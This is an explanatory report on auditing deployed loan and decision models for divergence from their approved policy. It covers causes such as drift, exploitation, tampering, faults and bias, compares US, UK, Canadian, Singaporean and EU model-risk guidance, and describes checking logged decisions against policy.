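# Auditing deployed decision models for divergence from intended policy

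## Decision models, written policies and the ways they come apart

Banks, insurers, online platforms and public bodies use statistical models to approve, refuse, price or flag cases such as loan applications, insurance claims, sellers' accounts and requests for benefits. A *decision model* is a model whose score or class, combined with thresholds and rules, determines or influences such a decision. Each model has an *intended policy*, the approved statement of what the model is for, which inputs and rules it may use, and what results are acceptable. An auditor of a deployed model checks whether the running system still follows that policy. A *divergence* is any difference between what the system does and what the policy requires, whatever its cause.

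An imaginary lender receives 10,000 applications for personal loans a month. Its policy is to approve an application when its model's estimate of default risk is below 8%, to verify income only for loans of $20,000 or more, and never to use protected traits such as race or sex. Default here means that the borrower falls three months behind within the first six months of the loan.

### From application to decision

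*Scoring and Modeling* (2024), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, explains credit scoring in text written for the agency's examiners in March 2007. The lender gathers facts about the applicant, such as time at the current address and past repayments. A scorecard assigns points to each fact, and the points add up to a score. Calibration turns the score into a probability of default. A cut-off separates approvals from refusals, and sometimes a person reviews cases in a band around it. Staff may also override the result, approving someone below the cut-off or refusing someone above it.

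Real decision chains can be longer. Earnest Operations, a US student lender, ran applications through two rounds of early refusals before a final risk score, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a July 2025 settlement whose allegations the firm denies. The early rounds included "knockout rules", fixed conditions that automatically refuse an applicant. The score then produced a recommended decision and interest rate, and underwriters could change either.

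Decisions can diverge from the policy at any step. The inputs may be wrong even when the formula is right. The FDIC notes that some banks did not report their customers' credit limits, so a scoring model might substitute the highest balance the customer had ever drawn. This made the customer seem to be using more of the available credit, which lowered the score. Someone may also alter the scoring code, so the same manual calls for controls over who can change it. Thresholds are often stored outside the model. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) recommends this, with each threshold recorded as policy, because operators can then adjust decisions without retraining. But it also means that editing one number in a settings file can change decisions while the model remains identical to the approved one. A rule can also be coded incorrectly.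 The imaginary lender's income check fails if the software compares $20,000 with the sum paid out after fees instead of the sum requested.

Decisions depart from written policy most easily when staff override the model. Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve every exception to the model. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that, until 2018, underwriters nonetheless overrode approvals and prices at their own discretion, with no set practice for recording why. The FDIC manual equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off score. Human review also does not reliably correct a poor score. An analysis of systems that flag doubtful predictions for a person describes two ways the review can fail (*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025)). The reviewer may accept the flagged prediction uncritically, or may override it in a pattern that follows protected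 traits and leaves the affected group worse off than the model alone would have.

### Breaking the policy and predicting badly

A model is accurate to the extent that its predictions match outcomes, and compliant to the extent that its decisions follow the policy. It can be either without being the other, and improving one sometimes damages the other.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined about 80,000 loans from a large US lending platform whose model obeyed the legal ban on using race and gender. They concluded that the model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected both errors but broken the law, so an auditor who looked only at predictive accuracy would prefer the illegal model.

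An accurate model may also violate its policy through misuse, for example if a manager starts using a card-default model to price mortgages. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) counts misuse of a sound, accurate model as a source of high risk.

An auditor also needs a policy specific enough that a decision can be shown to violate it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), which examines tests of rule-based decisions, accepts a single correct answer only where the policy and the facts of the case determine one, since discretionary tasks may have several. Earnest gave its underwriters a five-page appendix of factors to consider but no rule for weighing them. With such a document, two underwriters can reach opposite decisions on the same application, and an auditor cannot show that either departed from it.

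### Four causes of divergence

*Drift* is a change in the cases or the world that isn't an attempt to influence the model. For example, if petrol prices rise and people drive less, a motor insurer's model built on the old mileages predicts too many accidents.

*Exploitation* is a deliberate attempt to obtain decisions that the policy would not grant, by giving false inputs, corrupting training data or tampering. For example, a driver who lives in the city might register the car at a parent's house in the country to pay a lower premium. *Tampering* is an unauthorised change to the model, its parameters or its thresholds by someone with access to them.

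An *implementation fault* is an error in code, data feeds or settings that makes the running system differ from the approved one. For example, a benefits office might install a new form that swaps the day and month in dates of birth, making some claimants appear a few months too young to qualify.

*Bias* is a systematic difference between groups, in decisions or errors, that the policy or the law does not permit. For example, a hiring filter might mark applicants down for gaps in employment, so that mothers returning to work lose out to applicants who are no better qualified.

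These categories overlap, because bias is a result and drift, exploitation and faults are ways it can arise. Drift produces bias when applicants come from a group that the training data hardly covered. Exploitation produces it when rivals file false complaints against sellers of one nationality and a platform trains its fraud model on them. A fault produces it when software cuts off double surnames and then fails to match their owners to their credit records. The policy itself can also be biased. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, until June 2023 Earnest automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, before considering whether they could repay. If a system applied this rule perfectly, comparing its decisions with the policy would not reveal the bias.

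### Describing a change in the data

Statisticians have names for changes in data that apply whatever the cause. X stands for the inputs about a case and Y for its outcome, here whether the borrower defaults. P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs. Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Under *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of hospitals revising a treatment protocol, after which patients with the same features have different outcomes.

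A rough example shows why the distinction matters to the lender. Suppose half its approved borrowers are homeowners, who default at a rate of 2%, and half are tenants, who default at 6%. The overall rate is 4%. If tenants come to make up 85% of approved borrowers, the overall rate rises to 5.4% with no change in anyone's risk. This covariate shift leaves both groups below the 8% limit. If instead the mix stays at half and half and a downturn raises the two rates to 2.7% and 8.1%, the overall rate is again 5.4%, but this is concept shift, and the tenants' true risk is over the limit. The model was fitted to the old relationship between housing status and default, so it still estimates the tenants' risk at 6% and approves them.

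*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) points out that real shifts usually combine covariate shift and concept shift. Sometimes the two cannot be measured separately because there is no earlier data to compare with. If the lender starts accepting students with no credit history, for example, it has no earlier P(Y|X) for them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined where old and new inputs do not overlap.

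Neither label identifies the cause of a change. When applicants overstate their incomes, P(X) changes because stated incomes rise, and P(Y|X) changes because a stated $60,000 now stands for a lower actual income. General wage inflation could have much the same effect on both without any dishonesty. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) observes that skilled fraudsters can keep the profile of their transactions close to that of legitimate customers, so that P(X) hardly changes.

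### Outcomes that arrive late or never

An auditor can't measure P(Y|X) until outcomes are known. Solozobov calls the wait between a decision and its outcome the "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years in medicine. The imaginary lender's blind period is set at six months, during which it decides another 60,000 applications.

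*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) uses a simulated mental-health classifier to show how late outcomes can hide a model's deterioration. An alarm set to fire when the model's precision fell by more than 5% did so soon after the deterioration began if outcomes arrived immediately, but never fired if they arrived a month late. The simulation ran for only 20 steps, and a month's delay took up 18 of them, so the result illustrates how delay reduces the time left for detection but is little evidence of how good the alarm was.

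Some outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. This is the problem of *selective labels*, which *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes as having to evaluate a decision system with data that the same system produced. The problem also arises in bail decisions, since a judge who detains a defendant cannot see how that person would have behaved if released. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) classifies such settings by whether outcomes arrive immediately or late, and for all cases or only some. Lending falls into the hardest combination, late and only for some, and is harder still because the lender's own decisions determine which outcomes appear.

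*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows how much missing outcomes can distort an evaluation. It uses 390,644 applications made to the US lending platform LendingClub in 2012. Repayment outcomes existed for only 53,367 of them, about 14%. Another 180,903 applicants had recorded credit scores below the platform's minimum of 660, and none received a loan. Mansouri compared three models for predicting default by their average loss on the worst 5% of predictions. A model trained to give defaults double weight ranked best on issued loans but worst in an estimate for all applicants. The estimate extrapolates to people who never borrowed, so its ranking is uncertain, but the ranking on issued loans clearly cannot be assumed to hold for all applicants.

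Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce the uncertainty caused by hidden outcomes. When Mansouri raised the sample in simulations from 1,000 cases to 100,000, the range of possible values for the loss narrowed from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part due to hidden outcomes, about 0.095, did not shrink. Lenders commonly fill in the missing outcomes by "reject inference", which means assuming how refused applicants would have repaid, so an audit that relies on the filled-in data also relies on that assumption.

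### Who audits, and what they can see

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by the material they can obtain. White-box access covers the model's internals, its training data and the process that built it. Grey-box access covers deployment logs and settings but not the internals. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. A bank may have white-box access to its own scorecard but only grey-box access to one it bought.

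Developers see the most of a model but are judging their own work, so firms also use independent validators, who assess whether the model is sound and performs as expected for its intended use. Validators can usually inspect an in-house model, but the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods. Internal auditors check whether validation and monitoring work, generally without repeating them. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to data, records, systems and staff. With too little access, they can offer only limited assurance. US lenders also have compliance teams. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators, and everyone who worked at a lender subject to fair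 lending law described a unit dedicated to it.

Supervisors can demand documents and send in examiners without waiting for a complaint. Black and colleagues identify this power as the main force behind lenders' compliance work. However, these fair lending rules do not cover companies that sell credit scores, and FDIC examiners review parts of a bank's own model validation rather than validating models themselves. A supervisor may therefore know much more about a bank's procedures than about its model.

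Outside researchers, journalists and customers mostly have black-box access. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied was unusually open and gave them every variable in its risk model, but it withheld the risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same variables. But outsiders see behaviour that never comes up in a firm's own tests, and Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, conclude that no single party has complete visibility.

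### A lender whose figures have moved

At validation, the imaginary lender approved 6,000 loans in a month, or 60% of applications, and 240 of those loans (4.0%) defaulted early. Validation is the lender's *reference period*, the past period with which an auditor compares current behaviour. A year later, the lender approves 6,600 loans in a month, or 66% of applications, and about 356 of them (5.4%) default early.

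If 6,000 of the later loans had defaulted at the old 4.0%, the remaining 600 would have to account for some 116 defaults, a rate of 19%. So either the lender let in a small group far above its limit, or defaults also rose among the kind of borrower it had always approved. Neither total proves a breach. The policy limits the estimated risk of each applicant and sets no ceiling on approvals or defaults overall. Several explanations remain open:

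- A comparison website has begun to send applicants whose risk lies just under 8%. The lender approves more people, more of them default, and every decision follows the policy.
- The economy has worsened, and the same kinds of borrower default more often. This accounts for the 5.4% but not for the 66%.
- Applicants have learned that nobody verifies income below $20,000, and they overstate it. On paper each approval complies.
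- Someone with access has raised the threshold from 8% to 10%.
- A credit bureau's feed has stopped delivering some debts, the software reads the blanks as zero, and estimated risk falls.
- Loan officers are overriding more refusals than they used to.
- The model underestimates risk for one group and approves too many of its members. It may at the same time overestimate risk for another group, and two overall percentages would not show it.

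Several of these may hold at once. A downturn that makes honest borrowers default more often also gives other applicants a reason to overstate their income.

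## What financial supervisors expect of banks that use models

Bank supervisors publish guidance on how a bank should build, check and monitor its models. An auditor checking whether the imaginary lender neglected something would normally start with this guidance. The US guidance changed in April 2026, and the new text has much less detail for an auditor to hold a bank to.

### The US guidance of 2011

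In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from faulty or misused models. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced its replacement.

SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, allow only approved people to change model code, and log every change. It also called for them to study overrides, since a high rate could mean that the model needed revising. An auditor of the imaginary lender could have used all of these expectations. For example, a missing change log would have been a finding even if no one had yet shown that any decision was wrong.

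As a result, banks spent heavily on validation cycles, documentation and separate reporting lines, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Orrick adds that the old guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than its writers intended, especially at small community banks. In 2025 the OCC told those banks that it did not require annual model validation. SR 11-7 called for a yearly review that could be much lighter than a validation, but some banks or examiners had probably been treating the two as the same.

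### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a twelve-page document. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies now define a model more narrowly than before. A method counts only if it is complex and uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates. Simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and rule-based processes without such theory are excluded. The imaginary lender's estimate of default risk is a model if it is complex enough. Its 8% threshold and its rule for verifying income look more like excluded rules, although a bank could reasonably treat a score and its cut-off as one system. Whether the threshold is covered matters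 to an auditor because raising it is one possible reason for the lender's rising approvals. The agencies leave the choice of controls for anything outside the definition to the bank's general risk management.

Model risk now means possible "adverse financial consequences". A policy breach that harms applicants fits this definition poorly unless it also costs the bank money, for example through a fine or a lawsuit.

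How closely a bank should oversee a model depends on the model's *materiality*, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business, measured for example by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models used to manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements rank higher. The imaginary lender's model decides 10,000 applications a month, so it is material on both counts. For an immaterial model, such as one that forecasts how many envelopes the lender will need, the agencies suggest little more than keeping it on a list and noticing if its importance grows.

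The agencies also ask banks to consider risk across models. If the lender's approval model, pricing model and loss forecast all use the same credit bureau feed, a fault that turns missing debts into zeros will corrupt all three, so their agreement won't be evidence that they are correct.

The new text keeps the 2011 concept of *effective challenge*, which means that objective experts examine a model critically and can get it changed. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to be heard. The 2011 text used the terms incentives, competence and influence, and Orrick notes that it covered reporting lines and pay at length. The new text still mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators, but says that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure. An auditor can therefore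 no longer object merely because the lender's validator reports to the head of lending, and must instead argue that the review was poor.

Validation still has three parts. Validators check *conceptual soundness* by examining whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its use. Where the theory is hard to examine directly, they may compare the model with others or use methods that show which inputs drive its results. *Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened. If the lender's model had put the average risk of the 6,600 later borrowers at 4.0%, it would have predicted 264 early defaults, but 356 occurred, about 35% more. The agencies suggest that errors outside the bank's "established performance thresholds" may call for adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. But the bank sets those thresholds, so this error would be acceptable at a lender that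 tolerates errors of up to 40%.

The third part, *ongoing monitoring*, means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of the data or market conditions change. This is the closest part to what an auditor of a running model does. The text doesn't specify measures or intervals because the right ones depend on the model, its materiality and the availability of new data. Orrick lists discussions of early warning metrics, override analysis and checks on computer code among the material the agencies removed from this part. Early warnings are most useful during the imaginary lender's six-month blind period, when shifts in stated incomes or the approval rate are the only evidence it has.

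Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, the agencies advise limiting the model's use or watching it more closely, and telling the people who rely on it about its known weaknesses.

The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance as far as it can, and should monitor its results. A lender that buys credit scores can compare predicted with actual defaults without seeing any code. The bank should also document and justify any changes it made to suit its own customers. An auditor should look closely at these changes, because the vendor's tests may not cover them.

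The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick. If the imaginary lender's loans average $15,000, it lends about $1.1 billion a year and falls far below the new threshold. But the agencies say smaller banks may still find the guidance relevant if they use many complex models or their business is unusual for a community bank. A lender that decides nearly every loan by model could reasonably be counted among them.

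The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It still covers other machine-learning models. A single decision can therefore involve both covered and excluded systems. If the lender uses a language model to read payslips and pass the income figure to its scorecard, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. A validator of the scorecard should still ask whether the income figure is reliable, since it is one of the scorecard's most important inputs.

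### What follows when a bank ignores it

The guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's letter to the banks it supervises, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says "non-compliance with this guidance alone". The added "alone" makes explicit that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. The Federal Reserve puts this point in a footnote.

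If the imaginary lender never wrote a monitoring plan, an examiner could not criticise it for departing from SR 26-2. The examiner would have to show more than the missing plan. If losses from the unmonitored model grew until they threatened the bank, the examiner could call the neglect an unsafe practice. If the model had been refusing people on grounds that anti-discrimination law forbids, the examiner could criticise the lender for breaking that law.

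Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* describes a revised policy under which the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank.

The bank's own rules give an internal auditor a stronger basis for a finding. Many banks wrote the provisions of SR 11-7 into their internal policies. Orrick advises them to consider revising those policies, but until a bank does, a team that skips a required annual validation has broken the bank's policy, regardless of the supervisor's view.

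### The OCC's examiner framework for AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use "super intelligence". The OCC uses this term, taken from a recent executive order, for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence and their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", not for machines cleverer than people. The uses it lists include credit decisions and fraud detection. A footnote leaves AI models that are neither generative nor agentic under the April guidance, so the new framework mainly covers the generative and agentic models that guidance left out.

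The OCC's supervisory framework has sixteen components. The first, on purpose and permitted use, comes close to an intended policy for an AI system. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a bank may write down what a system is and isn't designed to do, who may call on it, which data it may use, what actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change. An auditor with such a document can compare each logged action with a stated permission.

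Examiners are to judge risk by the consequences of failure, the power given to the system and the degree of human oversight, more than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. In April, by contrast, the complexity of a method helped decide whether it counted as a model.

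The framework suggests that banks fit their monitoring measures, thresholds and reporting to a system's autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Monitoring rare events is useful for an agent that approves loans, because approving the same fraudster under 20 different names would barely change its average accuracy over 10,000 applications.

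The rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much is at stake. The OCC groups testing with auditability, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge under "assurance", meaning evidence that controls continue to work, so a successful test before launch is not enough.

The framework is an even weaker source of duties than SR 26-2. It sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. A bank may well prepare answers to the questions its examiner is likely to ask, but an auditor cannot cite an unanswered question as a breach.

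### Britain and Canada

The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects more, but of fewer firms. Its *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, sets out five principles on identifying models, governance, development and use, validation, and ways of limiting the remaining risk. It applies to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their regulatory capital, the financial cushion that the rules require. For these firms, it covers all models, including those unrelated to capital.

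The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023), its reply to comments on the draft, explains that the regulator defined models more broadly than SR 11-7 did in order to cover systems with qualitative outputs, such as one that recommends products to customers. The regulator also expects firms to consider applying parts of the framework to rule-based methods that are complex and strongly affect business decisions. The imaginary lender's single threshold would probably be too simple to qualify, but a system of several hundred knockout rules might.

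These expectations are not statutory rules, but a named senior manager answers for the whole framework, and the Prudential Regulation Authority wants to see evidence that the board exercises oversight. The authority planned to examine a sample of firms in the first year, and it reviewed firms' progress in 2025. In April 2026 it clarified that firms do not have to meet the expectations to get permission to use a capital model (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026).

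British firms objected to a demand that they rerun performance tests each time a model recalibrates itself on new data. They argued that this would take too much computing and would not be practical for every kind of model. The Prudential Regulation Authority merged the demand with its general one on model changes but kept the underlying concern that many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody has tested. Suppose the lender's model lowers its risk estimates by 0.1 percentage points each month, and staff review only changes of 0.5 points or more. After a year the estimates are 1.2 points lower and no review has taken place. An applicant whose risk the approved model put at 9% now scores 7.8% and gets the loan. Staff could detect the change by comparing the running model with the last approved version rather than with last month's.

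Canada's new rules are the most useful to an auditor. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated institutions, including insurers. It defines a model as having an input part, a processing part and a result part, and it accepts judgement as well as statistics as a basis for one. Five kinds of event should prompt an independent review:

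- the development of a new model
- a modification, including one to parameters or supporting operational components
- a breach of performance limits, for instance because of drift
- a significant change in the data, such as a new source or an altered definition
- the date set for a periodic review

At the imaginary lender, a new threshold would arguably be a changed parameter or supporting component, and the broken credit bureau feed would be a shift in data quality. Both would call for a review, but only if somebody notices them, so the monitoring provisions matter as much as the review triggers. OSFI says institutions should track a model's performance, its input data, how people use it, and outside dependencies such as software versions. It also lists excessive overrides among the reasons to retire a model, while the US agencies have dropped their discussion of overrides.

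OSFI wants each model's record to include its version, deployment date, approver, data sources and approved uses. An auditor can use this record to establish which version should have been running when the lender made a disputed decision, and compare it with the version that ran.

In the letter published with *Guideline E-23*, OSFI leaves each institution to decide when a model that learns continuously has materially changed. This is practical, but a bank that sets a high threshold may let small changes accumulate for years without approval. OSFI also favours approval before a change goes live, and suggests approval may be needed when a surrounding system changes, even if the model does not. Firms had asked for a grace period in which they could validate vendors' updates after installing them. OSFI refused, but it lets institutions adopt an exceptions policy for limited uses before validation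 is complete.

### Singapore and the European Union

On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on managing AI risk that take effect in phases. Its November 2025 consultation draft applied to all financial institutions and covered generative AI and AI agents, which the US agencies left out of their April guidance.

EU law treats using a credit model to calculate a bank's capital separately from using it to decide on loans. The European Central Bank explains how it interprets the capital rules in its guide to internal models, which it revised in July 2025 to add a section on machine learning. Under those rules, a bank needs the supervisor's permission before materially changing a model that helps calculate its capital. The model's ratings must also play a real part in approving credit, so the permission requirement often applies to the model that decides on loans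 too. The requirement does not apply to lenders that calculate capital with the standard formula.

The EU's AI Act applies whichever formula the lender uses. It classes AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Providers must design high-risk systems to keep logs and allow human oversight, and must keep monitoring them after sale. Lenders must also monitor the systems they use, although a bank can meet that duty by following the governance rules of financial law. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system conforms to the Act, unless the provider planned the change and described it in the original assessment. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

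| Regime | Scope | Force | Monitoring | Change control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC, April 2026 | Complex quantitative models, mainly at banks above $30 billion; no generative or agentic AI | Guidance; non-compliance alone draws no criticism | Performance as products, clients, data and markets change | Changes affect how often to validate; no detail on code | Absent from the list of changes to monitor |
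| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | Mainly generative and agentic AI | Aid for examiners; sets no expectations for banks | Average performance and rare, harmful events | New documentation and risk assessment after material changes | Under cybersecurity |
| Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23 | All models at firms that use their own capital models | Supervisory expectations; a senior manager is accountable | Continuing validation and performance monitoring | Small recalibrations count together | No principle of its own |
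| OSFI, E-23, from May 2027 | All models with more than negligible risk at federally regulated institutions | Supervisory expectations | Performance, use, inputs and outside dependencies | Modifications prompt review and approval | Cyber risk assessment before deployment, under separate guidelines |
| EU AI Act | AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness | Law, with fines | Duties on providers and users | New assessment after substantial modification | Names corrupted training data and deceptive inputs |

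### Where manipulation belongs

The US monitoring passage lists only changes that the bank makes or that happen around it, and omits attempts to deceive the model. A careful bank could still count deception as one of the listed changes, since applicants who have learned to overstate their income are in a sense a change in "clients", and their false figures make the data less relevant. Outcomes analysis would also show the extra defaults. A bank can therefore still see the damage, but the omission may lead it to the wrong remedy.

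Suppose the lender's model estimates a 4% risk of default for each of 1,000 borrowers who state an income of $60,000. 900 are truthful and default at 4%, for 36 defaults. The other 100 have inflated their incomes and default at 20%, for 20 more. The group's default rate is therefore 5.6%, or 1.4 times the estimate. When a model no longer performs, the agencies suggest adjustments, recalibration or redevelopment. If the lender multiplies all its estimates by 1.4, the estimate for the dishonest applicants rises from 4% to 5.6%, and they still get their loans. An honest applicant whose estimate rises from 6% to 8.4% is refused. Checking incomes on smaller loans would address the cause, but it would change the lender's rules, and a model validator may have no authority to suggest that.

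SR 11-7 dealt with tampering indirectly, through its controls over who could alter code. The model guidance no longer includes that detail, so tampering now fits most naturally under cybersecurity. The OCC's cybersecurity examination programme follows a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US standards body, and supplements the agency's wider examination of bank technology, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Updates Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program Structure, Keeps Procedures Unchanged* (2026). Such an examination is well placed to find an intruder. It is less likely to catch an employee with a valid password who raises the threshold from 8% to 10%, because the security system records a permitted user making a permitted edit. An employee of the investment firm Two Sigma altered live trading models without approval, according to the US securities regulator.

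The OCC's examiner framework is more explicit. According to Morrison Foerster, its cybersecurity component covers access rights and the integrity of data and models, and it treats an agent's permissions and tools as possible openings for attack. But the framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI. A conventional credit score, which the bank may rely on far more, falls under the April guidance, which does not address these issues.

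OSFI tells institutions to assess cybersecurity risk before they deploy a model and refers them to its separate guidelines on technology and operational risk. E-23's own means of detecting manipulation after deployment is to monitor inputs and performance, which can show that something has changed but not that the change was deliberate. Like E-23, the British principles have no heading for manipulation, although a check for untested changes could reveal tampering as readily as drift.

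The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against corrupted training data and against inputs designed to make the model err. The second requirement could be read either way on an applicant who lies about income. A stated income of $60,000 is an ordinary input that the model handles as designed, so the model has made no technical mistake. But a lawyer could reply that the applicant chose the number to get a wrong result. Even under this law, an auditor may therefore need fraud rules as well as AI rules to deal with such lies, the most common form of exploitation.

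In all of these regimes, evidence of manipulation is likely to be spread across the bank. Model validators hold the performance figures, the security team has the access logs, and fraud investigators have the forged payslips. An auditor who asks only for the model risk file will probably see that the model has become less accurate, but not why.

### The dispute over flexible guidance

The US agencies defend their approach by arguing that banks differ. The same model can carry different risks at two banks, and a practice that suits one may be wasteful or ineffective at another. On this view, a fixed list of checks makes banks work to prove they followed it, even for models that hardly matter. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, argued more broadly in a speech on 18 November 2026 that holding all banks to the same standards cannot produce sound supervision. He said the OCC is refocusing on material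 financial risk, according to Newsroom America's *OCC's Gould Vows to 'Double Down' on Deregulation* (2026). He noted that almost half of community banks have closed since the financial crisis. He also credited recent OCC actions with freeing an estimated $64 billion in capital for community banks, but those actions covered capital, credit and dealings with outside suppliers, so the figure is weak evidence of the effect of model guidance.

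British and Canadian supervisors heard similar complaints that their rules were too prescriptive, but conceded less. In Britain, seven respondents thought the draft rules for ranking models by risk were too prescriptive. The Prudential Regulation Authority let firms choose how to measure a model's complexity but insisted that they measure it. It argued that more complex models are prone to greater uncertainty, and that new modelling techniques call for a wider definition of a model. Canadian firms asked for a narrower definition, and OSFI replied that it had kept its own "intentionally broad". Both supervisors also say that their demands should be proportionate to risk. They disagree with the US agencies more about what a bank must do before it may use flexibility than about flexibility itself. In Canada, a bank must identify all its models and rate their risk before it may treat some of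 them less strictly.

A related worry is that banks will treat a lack of guidance as permission. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) argued in June that banks still have to face the risks of generative and agentic AI even if regulators find the technology too fast-moving for definitive guidance. The OCC's examiner framework has since filled part of this gap, but it doesn't oblige banks to do anything. The agencies also announced in April that they would ask for information on banks' use of AI, which may lead to firmer guidance.

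There is a fairly strong case that the US guidance is now too weak for the narrower purpose of finding divergence. The agencies cut passages on code checks, overrides and early warnings that described ways to discover that a running system had departed from its approved policy. Those passages were useful even to a bank whose model was sound. A well-run bank will keep the checks because it needs them, but if a bank drops them to save money, its examiner may have no grounds to object until losses or legal breaches appear. It is hard to estimate how much this will matter, because the agencies announced the change without publishing figures on what the old checks had cost or how many faults they had caught.

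## Checking logged decisions against the written policy

The most direct evidence of a divergence is in a decision system's logs of its own decisions. An auditor can check each decision against the policy without knowing its outcome, so the imaginary lender doesn't have to wait six months to see who defaults. The auditor turns the policy into tests, confirms that the running system is the approved one, replays the logged applications and looks for the cause of each mismatch.

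### Turning the policy into tests

The lender's three rules need exact wording before a computer can apply them. An estimated risk of 7.96% is below 8%, but software that rounds to one decimal place before comparing would treat it as 8.0% and refuse the applicant. The income rule needs to specify that the sum that counts is the sum requested, and it needs to define "verify" as something that leaves a record, such as a payslip filed before the approval.

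*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is about AI agents, but its scheme suits a loan model equally well. Each test has three possible results: comply, violate, or undecidable from the record. If the log omits a field that a rule depends on, the result is undecidable no matter how many events the log contains. For example, if the lender's log stores each applicant's stated income but not whether anyone verified it, the auditor can't test the income rule on any loan. The auditor should then report "undecidable", because "no violations found" would be misleading.

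Decisions alone may not show whether a model complies with the ban on protected traits either. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every case in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. The auditor therefore has to read the list of inputs from the model itself.

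### Matching the running system to the approved one

Next the auditor compares the running code, model parameters and thresholds with the approved versions. The usual tool is a *hash*, a short string computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file does. The lender stores the hash of each file it approves, and the auditor recomputes the hashes on the machine that makes the decisions. Hashing the archived copy would miss changes made only to the live files. This comparison should detect unapproved parameter changes like those at Two Sigma.

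A model that matches the written policy today may not have matched it last March. An employee could have raised the threshold for a month and restored it before the audit. To make such changes detectable, Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes storing a hash of the active settings with every decision, along with the versions of the rules and inputs. His format also identifies the deployment, which matters if the lender tests a new model on a fraction of its applicants. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter design in which software must prove that it ran code with a registered, audited hash before anyone relies on the result.

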